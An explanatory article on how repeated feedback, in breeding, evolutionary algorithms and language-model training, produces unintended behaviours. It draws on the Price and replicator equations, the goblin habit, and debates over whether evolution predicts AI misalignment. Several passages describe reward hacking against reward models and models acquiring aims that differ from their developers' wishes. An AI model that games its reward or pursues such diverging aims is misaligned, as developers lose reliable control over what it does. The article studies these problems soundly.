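# Unintended behaviours in systems shaped by repeated feedback

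## How repeated feedback shapes a system

Some systems acquire their behaviour through repeated feedback, without anyone specifying it in advance. A process produces variants, something scores them, and the variants that score well have more influence on the next round. Natural selection is the oldest example and the only one described here that nobody directs. Animal breeding works the same way, as do evolutionary algorithms, which are computer programs that search for solutions by roughly imitating biological evolution, and much of the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

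People use the method because it gets results that they could not specify by hand. No breeder could list the genes of a good dairy cow, for example. But the process responds only to the score, and the score rarely covers everything people want, so animals, programs and models regularly develop habits that nobody asked for.

### Three versions of the loop

A farmer who wants more milk records each cow's yield, breeds from the best, and does the same with their daughters. Because the cows' yields differ and part of the difference is inherited, the average rises over the generations. The farmer never alters genes directly and need not know which ones matter.

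Selection, in the broad sense that covers both herds and software, is any process that makes some variants more common because of how they scored or survived. The score that drives it is called the measure. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) lists three classical conditions for selection: variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. A herd bred for milk yield stops improving if any of these is missing. If the cows are identical, the farmer has nothing to choose between. If the farmer picks parents at random, the choice doesn't favour higher yields. If yield depends only on which field a cow grazes, the daughters of the best cows will do no better than the others.

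An evolutionary algorithm runs the farmer's routine on a computer. An engineer who wants a good delivery schedule starts with a few hundred random schedules and a fitness function, a formula that scores each schedule. The program might draw five schedules at random, copy the best one, and repeat until it has a new population. Drawing ten instead of five would give weak schedules less chance of being copied. The program then combines parts of the copies, adds small random changes, and scores the results. The fitness function is code, so the computer applies it exactly as written, including any mistakes.

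A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing one token after another according to these probabilities. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities. Researchers use the term "policy" for the rule that the weights encode. Reinforcement learning changes the policy through a cycle that Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The model produces answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

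*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. At every step, its experimental model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The training program subtracted the average score for the same question from each answer's score and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. The update makes the four right answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score equals the average, so the scores don't favour any answer. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

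The variants here are answers from a single network, not a population of models. As in the herd, each round starts from what the last round favoured, so a habit that catches on early has more chances to be reinforced later. Only answers that the model produces can be scored. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation, with no credit for near misses. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after some 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. What a system learns depends heavily on its prior, meaning what it was already inclined to do before the feedback began.

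### The stages of training a language model

Reinforcement learning comes late in the making of a language model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the earlier stages. Most stages change the model's weights, but they use different signals to determine the change.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token at each position. The signal is the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Nobody judges whether the text is true or polite. The result, called a base model, continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor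 of Florida, a law on internet gambling and an international convention on plant varieties.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction task but changes the text to prompts paired with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. Developers usually train the model to predict only the response. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe released by the Allen Institute for AI two years later, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

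Imitation has its limits, because for qualities such as tact it is much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Developers therefore show people alternative answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer with a single number. The language model itself does not change at this stage. The raters need not be human. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had another of its own models compare each pair of answers four times in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the company kept the winning and losing answers similar in length across the dataset to reduce length bias. This precaution makes sense because a reward model picks up whatever distinguishes the winning answers, including length if they tend to be longer.

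The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The effect can be large. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* reports that human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a language model trained hard enough against it will produce answers that score well but are not good, which is one form of reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage.

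For some tasks, a program can judge the output, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) prefers these checks because noise in a trained reward model could swamp the training signal. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a different reason, which is that neural reward models proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large runs. Automatic checks are more exact but also narrow. R1-Zero was rewarded for a correct result and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but it was neither rewarded nor penalised for how it reasoned.

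By 2026, these stages no longer follow a single sequence. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds, and newer ones in which a company trains separate specialists (nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3) and then trains one final model to reproduce what they do. Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of the computing, up from about 5% of the amount used for pretraining in DeepSeek-R1. All this training sits inside another loop, in which teams try several training settings, test the resulting checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and keep the best one. This is the farmer's routine again, with models in place of cows, and the choice depends on whatever the tests measure.

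### What "unintended" means

An unintended behaviour is something that no designer specified or wanted but that a system does reliably, rather than just once, after selection or training.

The definition assumes a designer, and natural selection has none. For wild animals, "unintended" can therefore only mean that selection did not favour the trait, which became common without benefiting the animals that have it. In breeding and training, somebody has a purpose, so "unintended" can also mean that a trait does not serve that purpose. A trait can be unintended in the second sense but not the first. For example, if a badly written fitness function scores useless schedules highly, selection favours those schedules even though nobody wanted them.

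Some behaviours that a reward does not specify are welcome. During training, R1-Zero began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, which *DeepSeek-R1* presents as the great success of the method. The same model also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. The reward specified neither behaviour, but only the mixing is unintended in the full sense. For the finished model, R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, and performance dropped slightly. The mixing may have helped slightly in reaching correct answers, or any extra demand may have reduced performance.

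### Selection for and selection of

To say what a process favoured, one has to separate the trait that made the difference from the traits that merely came with it. The philosopher Elliott Sober supplied the standard vocabulary in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and restated it briefly in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). Selection *for* a trait occurs when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection *of* a trait requires only that organisms with it are on average fitter than those without it, for whatever reason.

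Sober uses a child's toy to illustrate the difference between selection for a property and selection of one. As Luque describes it, the toy has four platforms, one above another, with wide holes in the top platform and narrower ones further down. Balls of various sizes and colours start at the top, and when the toy is shaken, only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls happen to be green, so a layer of green balls collects there. There was selection for small size and selection of green. Colour played no part, because a large green ball would have stuck on the way down and a small red one would have dropped through.

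In biology, for example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and every animal whose heart does one has a heart that does both. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* that in such a case there is no fact about which trait natural selection favoured. A breeder might have one trait in mind, but natural selection has no mind, and the two traits always succeed together. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, agrees that selection is mindless but argues that this doesn't matter, because "selection for" is a claim about causes, and experiments can tell causes apart. Someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can try each separately, and a biologist can disable one gene and leave its neighbour working. Sober's argument is stronger, because his opponents grant that there is a fact about which trait causes reproductive success,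 and that is all "selection for" means on his definition.

Researchers can often easily test which features of a trained model's answer the feedback rewards by changing one feature, leaving the rest alone, and scoring the answer again. If an automatic check produces the score, they can simply read its code to see what it rewards. A reward model is harder to inspect because it is another neural network.

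Selection for a trait can also occur without any trait becoming more common. Ciprian Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* revisits another of Sober's examples, a population in which one type resists predators better and the other resists disease better. If the two advantages balance exactly, neither type spreads, even though both kinds of resistance keep saving lives. Likewise, a behaviour whose frequency stays flat through training may be under two opposing pressures, and its frequency may change quickly once one of them is removed.

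The toy misleads in one respect, because it only filters, and Luque objects that selection needs no filter. In his alternative, a blue ball adds two copies of itself in each generation, a red ball adds one, and no ball disappears. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red. Reinforcement learning is closer to this picture. It makes bad answers very rare by making other answers more probable, without removing the bad ones from the model's repertoire.

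### How an unspecified behaviour can arise

In a small, well-documented case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. The case is useful because it shows several ways an unintended behaviour can arise.

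The measure used for feedback may directly reward the unintended behaviour. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

Or the behaviour may occur together with something else that the measure rewards, as green did with smallness. The goblin figures are consistent with this, since answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have been for the playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a duller noun and scoring the same answer again would help to show which one was rewarded.

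A behaviour can also generalise to situations where it was never rewarded. The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in answers written under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instructions.

Finally, a habit may survive because nothing selects against it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI measured a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" but did not find it especially alarming. A single "little goblin" in an answer does no harm, and no test score fell. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, and answers mentioning goblins later turned up in its supervised fine-tuning data. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction to suppress them.

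## The mathematics shared by natural selection and training

Biologists and machine-learning researchers developed most of their equations separately, but several of them match. These equations describe how the share of a trait in a population, or the probability of a behaviour in a model, changes with each round of feedback. They explain how a slight preference in the score can make a rare habit common, and why the rarest habits take so long to start spreading. They do not settle whether evolution and training produce similar results, and researchers disagree sharply about what human evolution implies for AI.

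### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published the most general of these equations in 1970. It splits the change in an average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z stands for any trait with a numerical value, such as a cow's milk yield, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is an animal's number of offspring divided by the average number, so the average w is 1. A cow with a w of 1.5 has 50% more offspring than the average cow.

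Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures the change due to selection. It is positive when animals with more of the trait leave more offspring. E(wΔz) is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. If some of the best cows gave more milk because of good pasture, their daughters will give less than they did. E(wΔz) is then negative and cancels part of the gain from selection.

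Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, allows the population to be any set whose members can be assigned probabilities, not just a group of animals. A language model's possible outputs form such a set, and each output's probability is its share of the population.

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs contain some verbal habit, and feedback gives those outputs a weight of 1.2 and all others a weight of 1.0. The average weight is 1.004, so relative fitness is about 1.195 with the habit and 0.996 without it. Let z be 1 for an output with the habit and 0 for any other, so that its mean, z̄, is the habit's share of outputs. The covariance between relative fitness and z is about 0.0039, so the share rises from 2% to about 2.39% in one round.

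This small change compounds because each round multiplies the habit's odds (the ratio of outputs with it to outputs without it) by 1.2. The odds start at 2 to 98. The habit's share of outputs is about 11% after ten rounds, more than 50% after 22, and about 97% after 40. Someone who read a few dozen outputs during the first rounds would probably not notice the habit.

In this example the outputs pass to the next round unchanged, so E(wΔz) is zero. If a clean-up step deletes the habit from a tenth of the outputs that have it, this term becomes −0.0024 and the share reaches only 2.15%. If the step deletes it from a fifth of them, the share falls to 1.9%, although the feedback still favours the habit as much as before. Errors in copying can also spread a trait that selection does not favour at all.

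A covariance shows only that two things go together, so it captures what Sober calls selection *of* a trait but can't establish selection *for* it. The habit would have the same covariance if the feedback rewarded something else that usually came with it. Biologists have a version of the equation for such cases, which includes several linked traits.

### The replicator equation and the policy gradient

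When the rounds are very small and frequent, growth becomes continuous and follows the replicator equation. This comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members use competing strategies. A strategy's share p grows at the rate p(r − r̄), where r is its payoff and r̄ is the population's average payoff. If there are only two strategies and one has an advantage of Δr, its payoff exceeds the average by (1 − p)Δr, and so:

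dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δr

Growth is slow when p is near 0 because there are few copies to multiply. It is also slow when p is near 1 because almost the whole population already has the better strategy, so the average payoff is nearly as high as that strategy's payoff. The factor p(1 − p) is also the variance of a yes-or-no trait with share p, so the growth rate is a continuous version of Price's covariance term.

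A single model has no population, but the probability that it takes an action can be treated as the share of a population that takes it. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws on this equivalence, which Bloembergen and colleagues described in 2015. The remaining question is whether training changes the probability in the way that selection changes the share.

Much reinforcement learning uses a policy gradient. The algorithm estimates how the expected reward would respond to a slight change in each adjustable number, then moves every number in the direction that raises the reward. For two behaviours one number is enough, the logarithm of the odds, written θ. The softmax function, which neural networks use to turn such numbers into probabilities, converts θ to p. The expected reward rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p)Δr, so the algorithm moves θ at that rate. But p moves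 by only p(1 − p) for each unit of θ. Multiplying the two gives the speed of the habit under the plain gradient:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²Δr

(Giving each behaviour its own adjustable number doubles the speed and changes nothing else.)

A rare behaviour starts slowly under either equation, because a given change in the odds adds little to a small probability. The plain gradient slows it further by barely changing the odds, because a behaviour that the model seldom produces contributes little to the average reward. The table gives the time a behaviour needs to reach 50%, in units where Δr and the learning rate both equal 1.

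| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |

Developers can choose a different learning rate for each rule, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% makes the climb 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation and more than nine times as long under the plain gradient.

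A variant called the natural gradient removes the extra delay. It measures a step by how far the output probabilities move rather than how far θ moves. For two behaviours, this amounts to dividing the gradient by p(1 − p). The log-odds then rise at a constant rate of Δr, so dp/dt is again p(1 − p)Δr, which is the replicator equation. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the general rule that each step multiplies an action's probability by an exponential of its value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The verbal habit grew in the same way, with its odds multiplying by 1.2 each round.

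*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that a multiplicative rule of this kind becomes the replicator equation as the steps shrink. It also proves that a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. The softmax function never produces an exact zero, but a behaviour too rare to appear in any training sample has, in effect, a probability of zero.

Real training algorithms don't all follow the same column. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised form of PPO, a widely used algorithm, follows the replicator equation in continuous time. DeepSeek's practice of dividing each score by the group's standard deviation boosts rare successes somewhat, since the standard deviation is small when successes are rare. Clay and colleagues found that a model learned a film quotation only if it already produced it often enough, which fits the general pattern,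 though the two models they compared also differed in size. Neither column can be used to predict how a whole network will change, because all its behaviours depend on the same weights and training on one can make another more or less common.

The same slowness appears when a behaviour has to be unlearned. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes a coin game in which the learner wins a round by choosing the same side as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, a plain-gradient learner had made tails so improbable that it was slow to return to it. Adding a third option that always lost made this learner's shortfall, compared with playing tails throughout, grow in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a learner with a multiplicative rule stayed constant.

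The plain gradient's formula is symmetrical in p and 1 − p. If a developer corrects a faulty reward after a habit has reached 99%, the habit takes as long to fall to 50% as it would have taken to rise there from 1%, given a reward difference of the same size. The correction may therefore appear to have little effect at first.

### Selection among policies inside one network

These equations treat a behaviour as a single act, but a whole way of behaving can also spread. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt has the label A and refuses when it has the label B. "Bob" does the opposite. After training, the model imitated each character about half the time.

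The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model soon answered almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although both labels came with the same questions. There was selection for correct answers on A, and selection of refusal on B because Alice had both traits. Training on B had the mirror-image effect.

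Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters in by hand, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training does this. Their mathematical result applies to any mixture of fixed policies. The plain gradient drives the share of every policy with less than the best reward towards zero. When several policies tie for the best reward, those that were more common at the start pull further ahead, whereas under the replicator equation policies with equal rewards keep the same ratio to each other. Gradient training can therefore strengthen a habit relative to an equally rewarded alternative just because the habit was already more common.

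### What a KL penalty does

The KL penalty leads to a similar formula. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a reward problem with a KL term. The aim is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A larger β makes movement more costly. The best possible policy has a simple form:

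π* ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

Here π₀ is an output's probability in the reference model, r is its reward, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The case of two behaviours whose rewards differ by Δr shows where the exponential comes from. Shifting a little more probability to the better behaviour raises the expected reward by Δr per unit shifted, and raises the penalty by β times the increase in log-odds so far. Under the best policy these two rates are equal, so the log-odds have risen by Δr/β, which multiplies the odds by exp(Δr/β).

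If the reference model shows an unwanted behaviour 0.1% of the time and the reward favours it by 0.5, a β of 0.1 raises the log-odds by 5. This multiplies the odds by about 148, so the behaviour ends up in about 13% of outputs. Halving β to 0.05 brings it to about 96%, while raising β to 0.5 keeps it below 0.3%. The outcome is therefore very sensitive to β, which developers often choose by trial and error.

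The optimum has the same form as the policy the natural gradient produces after a number of steps, namely the starting probability times an exponential of accumulated reward. For the verbal habit, with its weight of 1.2, about 27 rounds would multiply the odds by 148. In effect, the KL penalty limits the total amount of selection.

The penalty does not separate good changes from bad ones. An improvement with a reward advantage of 0.5 gets the same multiplier as an unwanted habit with that advantage, so raising β to suppress the habit suppresses the improvement equally. Outputs with equal rewards also keep the ratio they had in the reference model, which preserves any bad habits that do not affect the reward. These results describe the best policy under the penalty. An actual run may stop before reaching that policy, and the network may be unable to represent it exactly.

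### Frank's general law

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, has extended the Price equation to cover most learning algorithms. The extension starts from a fact about covariance: the covariance of fitness and a trait equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against it. If milk yields have a standard deviation of 1,000 litres and each extra 1,000 litres adds 0.2 to a cow's relative fitness, selection raises the average by 200 litres, before any loss through imperfect inheritance. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, generalises this to many traits or parameters at once:

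Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

In this law, θ is the full list of traits or weights. The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight. The metric, M, determines how far the system moves for a given force. The bias, b, contains changes that do not come from the present force, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

For a herd, M is the table of variances and covariances of its traits. A network in training has no variances because it has only one set of weights. Frank connects the two cases by letting the population shrink around its average. The slopes then become gradients, and the algorithm's scaling of its steps replaces the variances. In simple gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, M is the step size, equal in all directions. Adam, a popular refinement, adjusts the scale for each weight and adds momentum. The law also covers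 Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs, because multiplying a prior probability by the likelihood of new data has the same form as multiplying a variant's share by its fitness.

Frank describes the law as "not an empirical hypothesis" and as a way of partitioning change into parts, and does not claim it proves that evolution and training are alike. The Price equation underneath it defines fitness by which variants actually became more common, so no observation could contradict the equation. Every process of this kind fits the law, so the fact that two of them fit it is no evidence that they will produce similar behaviour.

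The law is more useful for showing where natural selection and training differ, and the important difference is in M. A herd with no variation in a trait cannot respond to selection on it, however large the benefit would be. Strong selection also uses up variation, and the response then stalls until mutation restores that variation. Gradient descent has no such limit, because the algorithm sets M and the weights can move in any direction that has a slope. Reinforcement learning is partly subject to the same limit, because its gradient comes from sampled outputs.

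### Where evolution and training differ

In a population, unrelated traits can occur in different individuals, so selection can remove one without disturbing the other. A neural network stores all its behaviours in one set of weights, so an update that strengthens one behaviour may alter many others.

Natural selection also shapes behaviour indirectly, through genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI. The human genome has about three billion bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and a whole brain has to grow from it. Selection can add only a little information to the genome in each generation. Gradient descent, by contrast, computes an adjustment for each of billions or trillions of weights on every batch of text.

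Mutations occur whether or not they would help, so a breeder who wants calmer dogs has to wait for calmer puppies to be born. In training, the gradient gives the direction to change every weight at once to improve the training measure. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay responding to the book, infers that training should be much better than breeding at removing unwanted behaviour. That seems right where the measure penalises the behaviour, but training is equally efficient at strengthening whatever a faulty measure rewards. Part of reinforcement learning also still resembles mutation, since the model draws its outputs at random before anything scores them.

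Another difference is that developers choose the feedback in training, through the text, tasks and rewards, whereas natural selection has no designer. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this difference against an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that AI systems undergo natural selection because they already vary, differ in success and pass on their features. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these minimal conditions for natural selection. But they treat natural selection as a matter of degree and place AI development far from the typical case, because engineers make large planned changes, copy ideas between lineages and pick the traits they want. They compare it to domestication, which can favour docility. The comparison would no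 longer hold if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* makes the same comparison with dogs. People bred dogs to live with them, and most of the breeds that attack humans unprompted were selected for aggression. According to the essay, this does not settle how a dog-like mind would behave if it were far more intelligent than its owners. Choosing a reward can also have unintended effects. For example, OpenAI rewarded playfulness, and its models began mentioning goblins.

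### What human evolution predicts for AI

The best-known argument from evolution to AI is that training an AI to be helpful may produce a system that wants something other than to help, just as selection for reproduction produced a species that wants other things. Human ancestors were the individuals whose genes spread, yet people today do not set out to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of their genes that they pass on, through relatives as well as their own children, and many use contraception.

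In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares claims that people regularly give up some genetic fitness for other things they value, which is hard to dispute. He also makes the stronger claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness.

In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares uses food to explain how behaviour shaped by feedback might go wrong when circumstances change. A taste for sugar and fat led human ancestors to eat well, given the foods available to them. Once people could make biscuits and crisps, the same taste led them to eat badly. Soares expects the good behaviour of today's AI systems to fail in a similar way as the systems become more capable. He calls a sudden version of this a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities extend to many new areas at once but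 its good behaviour does not. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes his description of this and disputes it.

The main reply is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Pope argues that natural selection shaped human minds less directly than developers train models. It shaped a genome that builds a learning brain, and the brain acquires its values during a single life. At a cautious two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, after which natural selection makes one small change to the gene pool. What most animals learn is lost when they die, but humans pass some of their learning on through culture, and Pope thinks this explains their sudden rise in ability. AI development does not involve losing nearly everything that systems learn, so Pope sees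 no reason to expect a similar jump from the same cause.

Pope's argument about values follows from the same picture. Each person learns from scratch, so people in the ancestral and modern environments are more like two separate training runs on different data than one trained system in two settings. Differences between the two groups are therefore weak evidence about how a single trained model will behave when its situation changes.

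This is convincing for values that people learn. For example, a child who never encounters ice cream will not come to want it. It is less convincing for the innate rewards that guide the learning. Natural selection made sweetness appealing in one environment, and the same genes now operate in another, where they reward something different, so the old comparison of training and use still holds for these rewards. The nearest counterpart in AI is probably a reward model trained on one set of comparisons and then used to score answers unlike any of them. The food example may therefore be more informative about rewards that still operate after conditions have changed than about the values of a finished model.

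In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if people consciously pursued genetic fitness above all else, everyone would count that as a reason for optimism about AI, so the fact that people do not must be at least a slight reason for pessimism. This logic is sound, but it does not establish how strong the evidence is. Mowshowitz also questions whether Pope's picture is reassuring. If values depend mainly on the details of each learner's training, new systems trained with new methods on new data could turn out differently each time. AI systems that help to train their successors would also resemble the cultural transmission that Pope holds responsible for the jump in human capabilities.

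Part of the disagreement is about whether to compare training a model to human learning or to evolution. Pope compares it to the learning a person does over a lifetime. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares it to evolution, pointing out that networks have separate phases of training and use while people do not, and that pretraining uses an internet's worth of text. Each comparison fits only some features of training. Gradient descent adjusts behaviour directly, as learning does, but it also builds the system from nearly random weights, which a person's learning does not have to do.

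Other critics question the premise that humans turned out badly by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence enormously increased human genetic fitness. That is true so far, but it is compatible with Soares's weaker claim, because people can spread their genes without caring about them. Mowshowitz adds that this link is weakening as culture changes faster and more people live in cultures where families have few children.

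Calling genetic fitness evolution's goal is also imprecise. In the Price equation, fitness measures how strongly selection acts on traits. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a post, makes this objection. One respondent accepts most of the biology but still considers natural selection a reasonable analogy for an AI that learns the wrong aims. The respondent has a point, since the analogy requires only that people's aims differ from whatever made their ancestors successful.

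A stronger objection is that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could hardly have made humans desire it. Language models can explain both genetic fitness and what their developers want from them, so training at least has the right concept to work with. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* makes this point and adds that having a concept does not guarantee acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the greater capacity of gradient descent makes matters worse. They argue that genes that produce real friendliness were a compact way of making humans who seemed friendly, whereas a network has room for vast numbers of separate conversational patterns and does not need the compact solution. This is a conjecture about how networks differ from humans, so the human case can't confirm it.

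Experience with AI so far favours neither side outright. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist objects that people routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. This is a fair reply to the claim that training never works as intended, but it has less force against Soares, who is concerned about behaviour outside the conditions of training.

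In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, states that a model trained with some reward function will not necessarily have the goal of maximising that reward, or even know what it is. Human evolution supports this modest conclusion, because humans are a counterexample to the idea that success on a measure always produces a desire for the measure, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. But one species shaped through a genome is poor evidence about quantities, such as how far an AI's aims will depart from its developers' wishes and in what direction, and experiments on networks are better. For example, the model that learned to answer as Alice scored well throughout its training and refused every question that came with the other label.

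## Where new behaviours come from

Feedback can strengthen only what a system already does at least occasionally, as the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues showed. The new behaviours a system develops therefore depend largely on what it tries in the first place.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each training step, or about 5.3 million over the whole run. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 10,000 would turn up about once every 20 steps, giving the reward several hundred chances to act on it. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 100 million would have only about a 5% chance of turning up at all. Both figures assume that the behaviour's frequency stays the same until the reward acts on it. In practice, training on other things can change that frequency, so a behaviour that is too rare to be rewarded at first can become common enough later, as biologists have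 observed in bacteria.

### The citrate experiment

In 1988 Richard Lenski, a biologist at Michigan State University, founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move some of each population into fresh broth, where limited glucose restricts growth. They also freeze samples every 500 generations, as National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes, and can revive them later.

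The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Selection would strongly favour a cell that could, because it would have a large food supply to itself. Yet Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that the first weak citrate eaters appeared just before generation 31,500, in one population. Stronger ones became the majority shortly after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that after 30 years none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability.

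The delay has two obvious explanations. The trait might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might depend on earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated. Blount tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen samples of different ages. If the mutation were just rare, old and recent cells should be equally likely to produce it.

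Blount found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral type, so the rate for those cells is very probably below one in 2.8 trillion. None appeared among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations either. Cells from later generations produced the trait significantly more often, though still very rarely. Earlier mutations had therefore made the trait more likely to evolve.

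The genetic details fit this account. *E. coli* already had a silent gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put the gene under the control of a switch that is active when oxygen is present. Further copies then strengthened the trait. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues found important mutations in another gene, *gltA*, both before and after the bacteria began to eat citrate.

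Since no cell could yet eat citrate, selection can't have favoured the earlier mutations for helping with that. They must have spread for other reasons, or by chance. Eating citrate would have benefited all twelve populations from the start, but they differed in the mutations they had picked up along the way.

This is one event in one population, and many changes in the experiment depended less on history. For example, the cells became bigger in all twelve populations. Blount expects history to matter most for new abilities that selection cannot easily build gradually, because they need earlier changes that bring none of the eventual benefit.

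### Animals that drifted back to instinct

The bacteria lacked a useful variant for a long time. Animal trainers have had the opposite problem, where the animal keeps producing behaviour that the reward does not favour.

Keller and Marian Breland ran a business in Arkansas that trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. They used operant conditioning, which means giving a reward, usually food, when the animal does what the trainer wants. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a pattern of failures.

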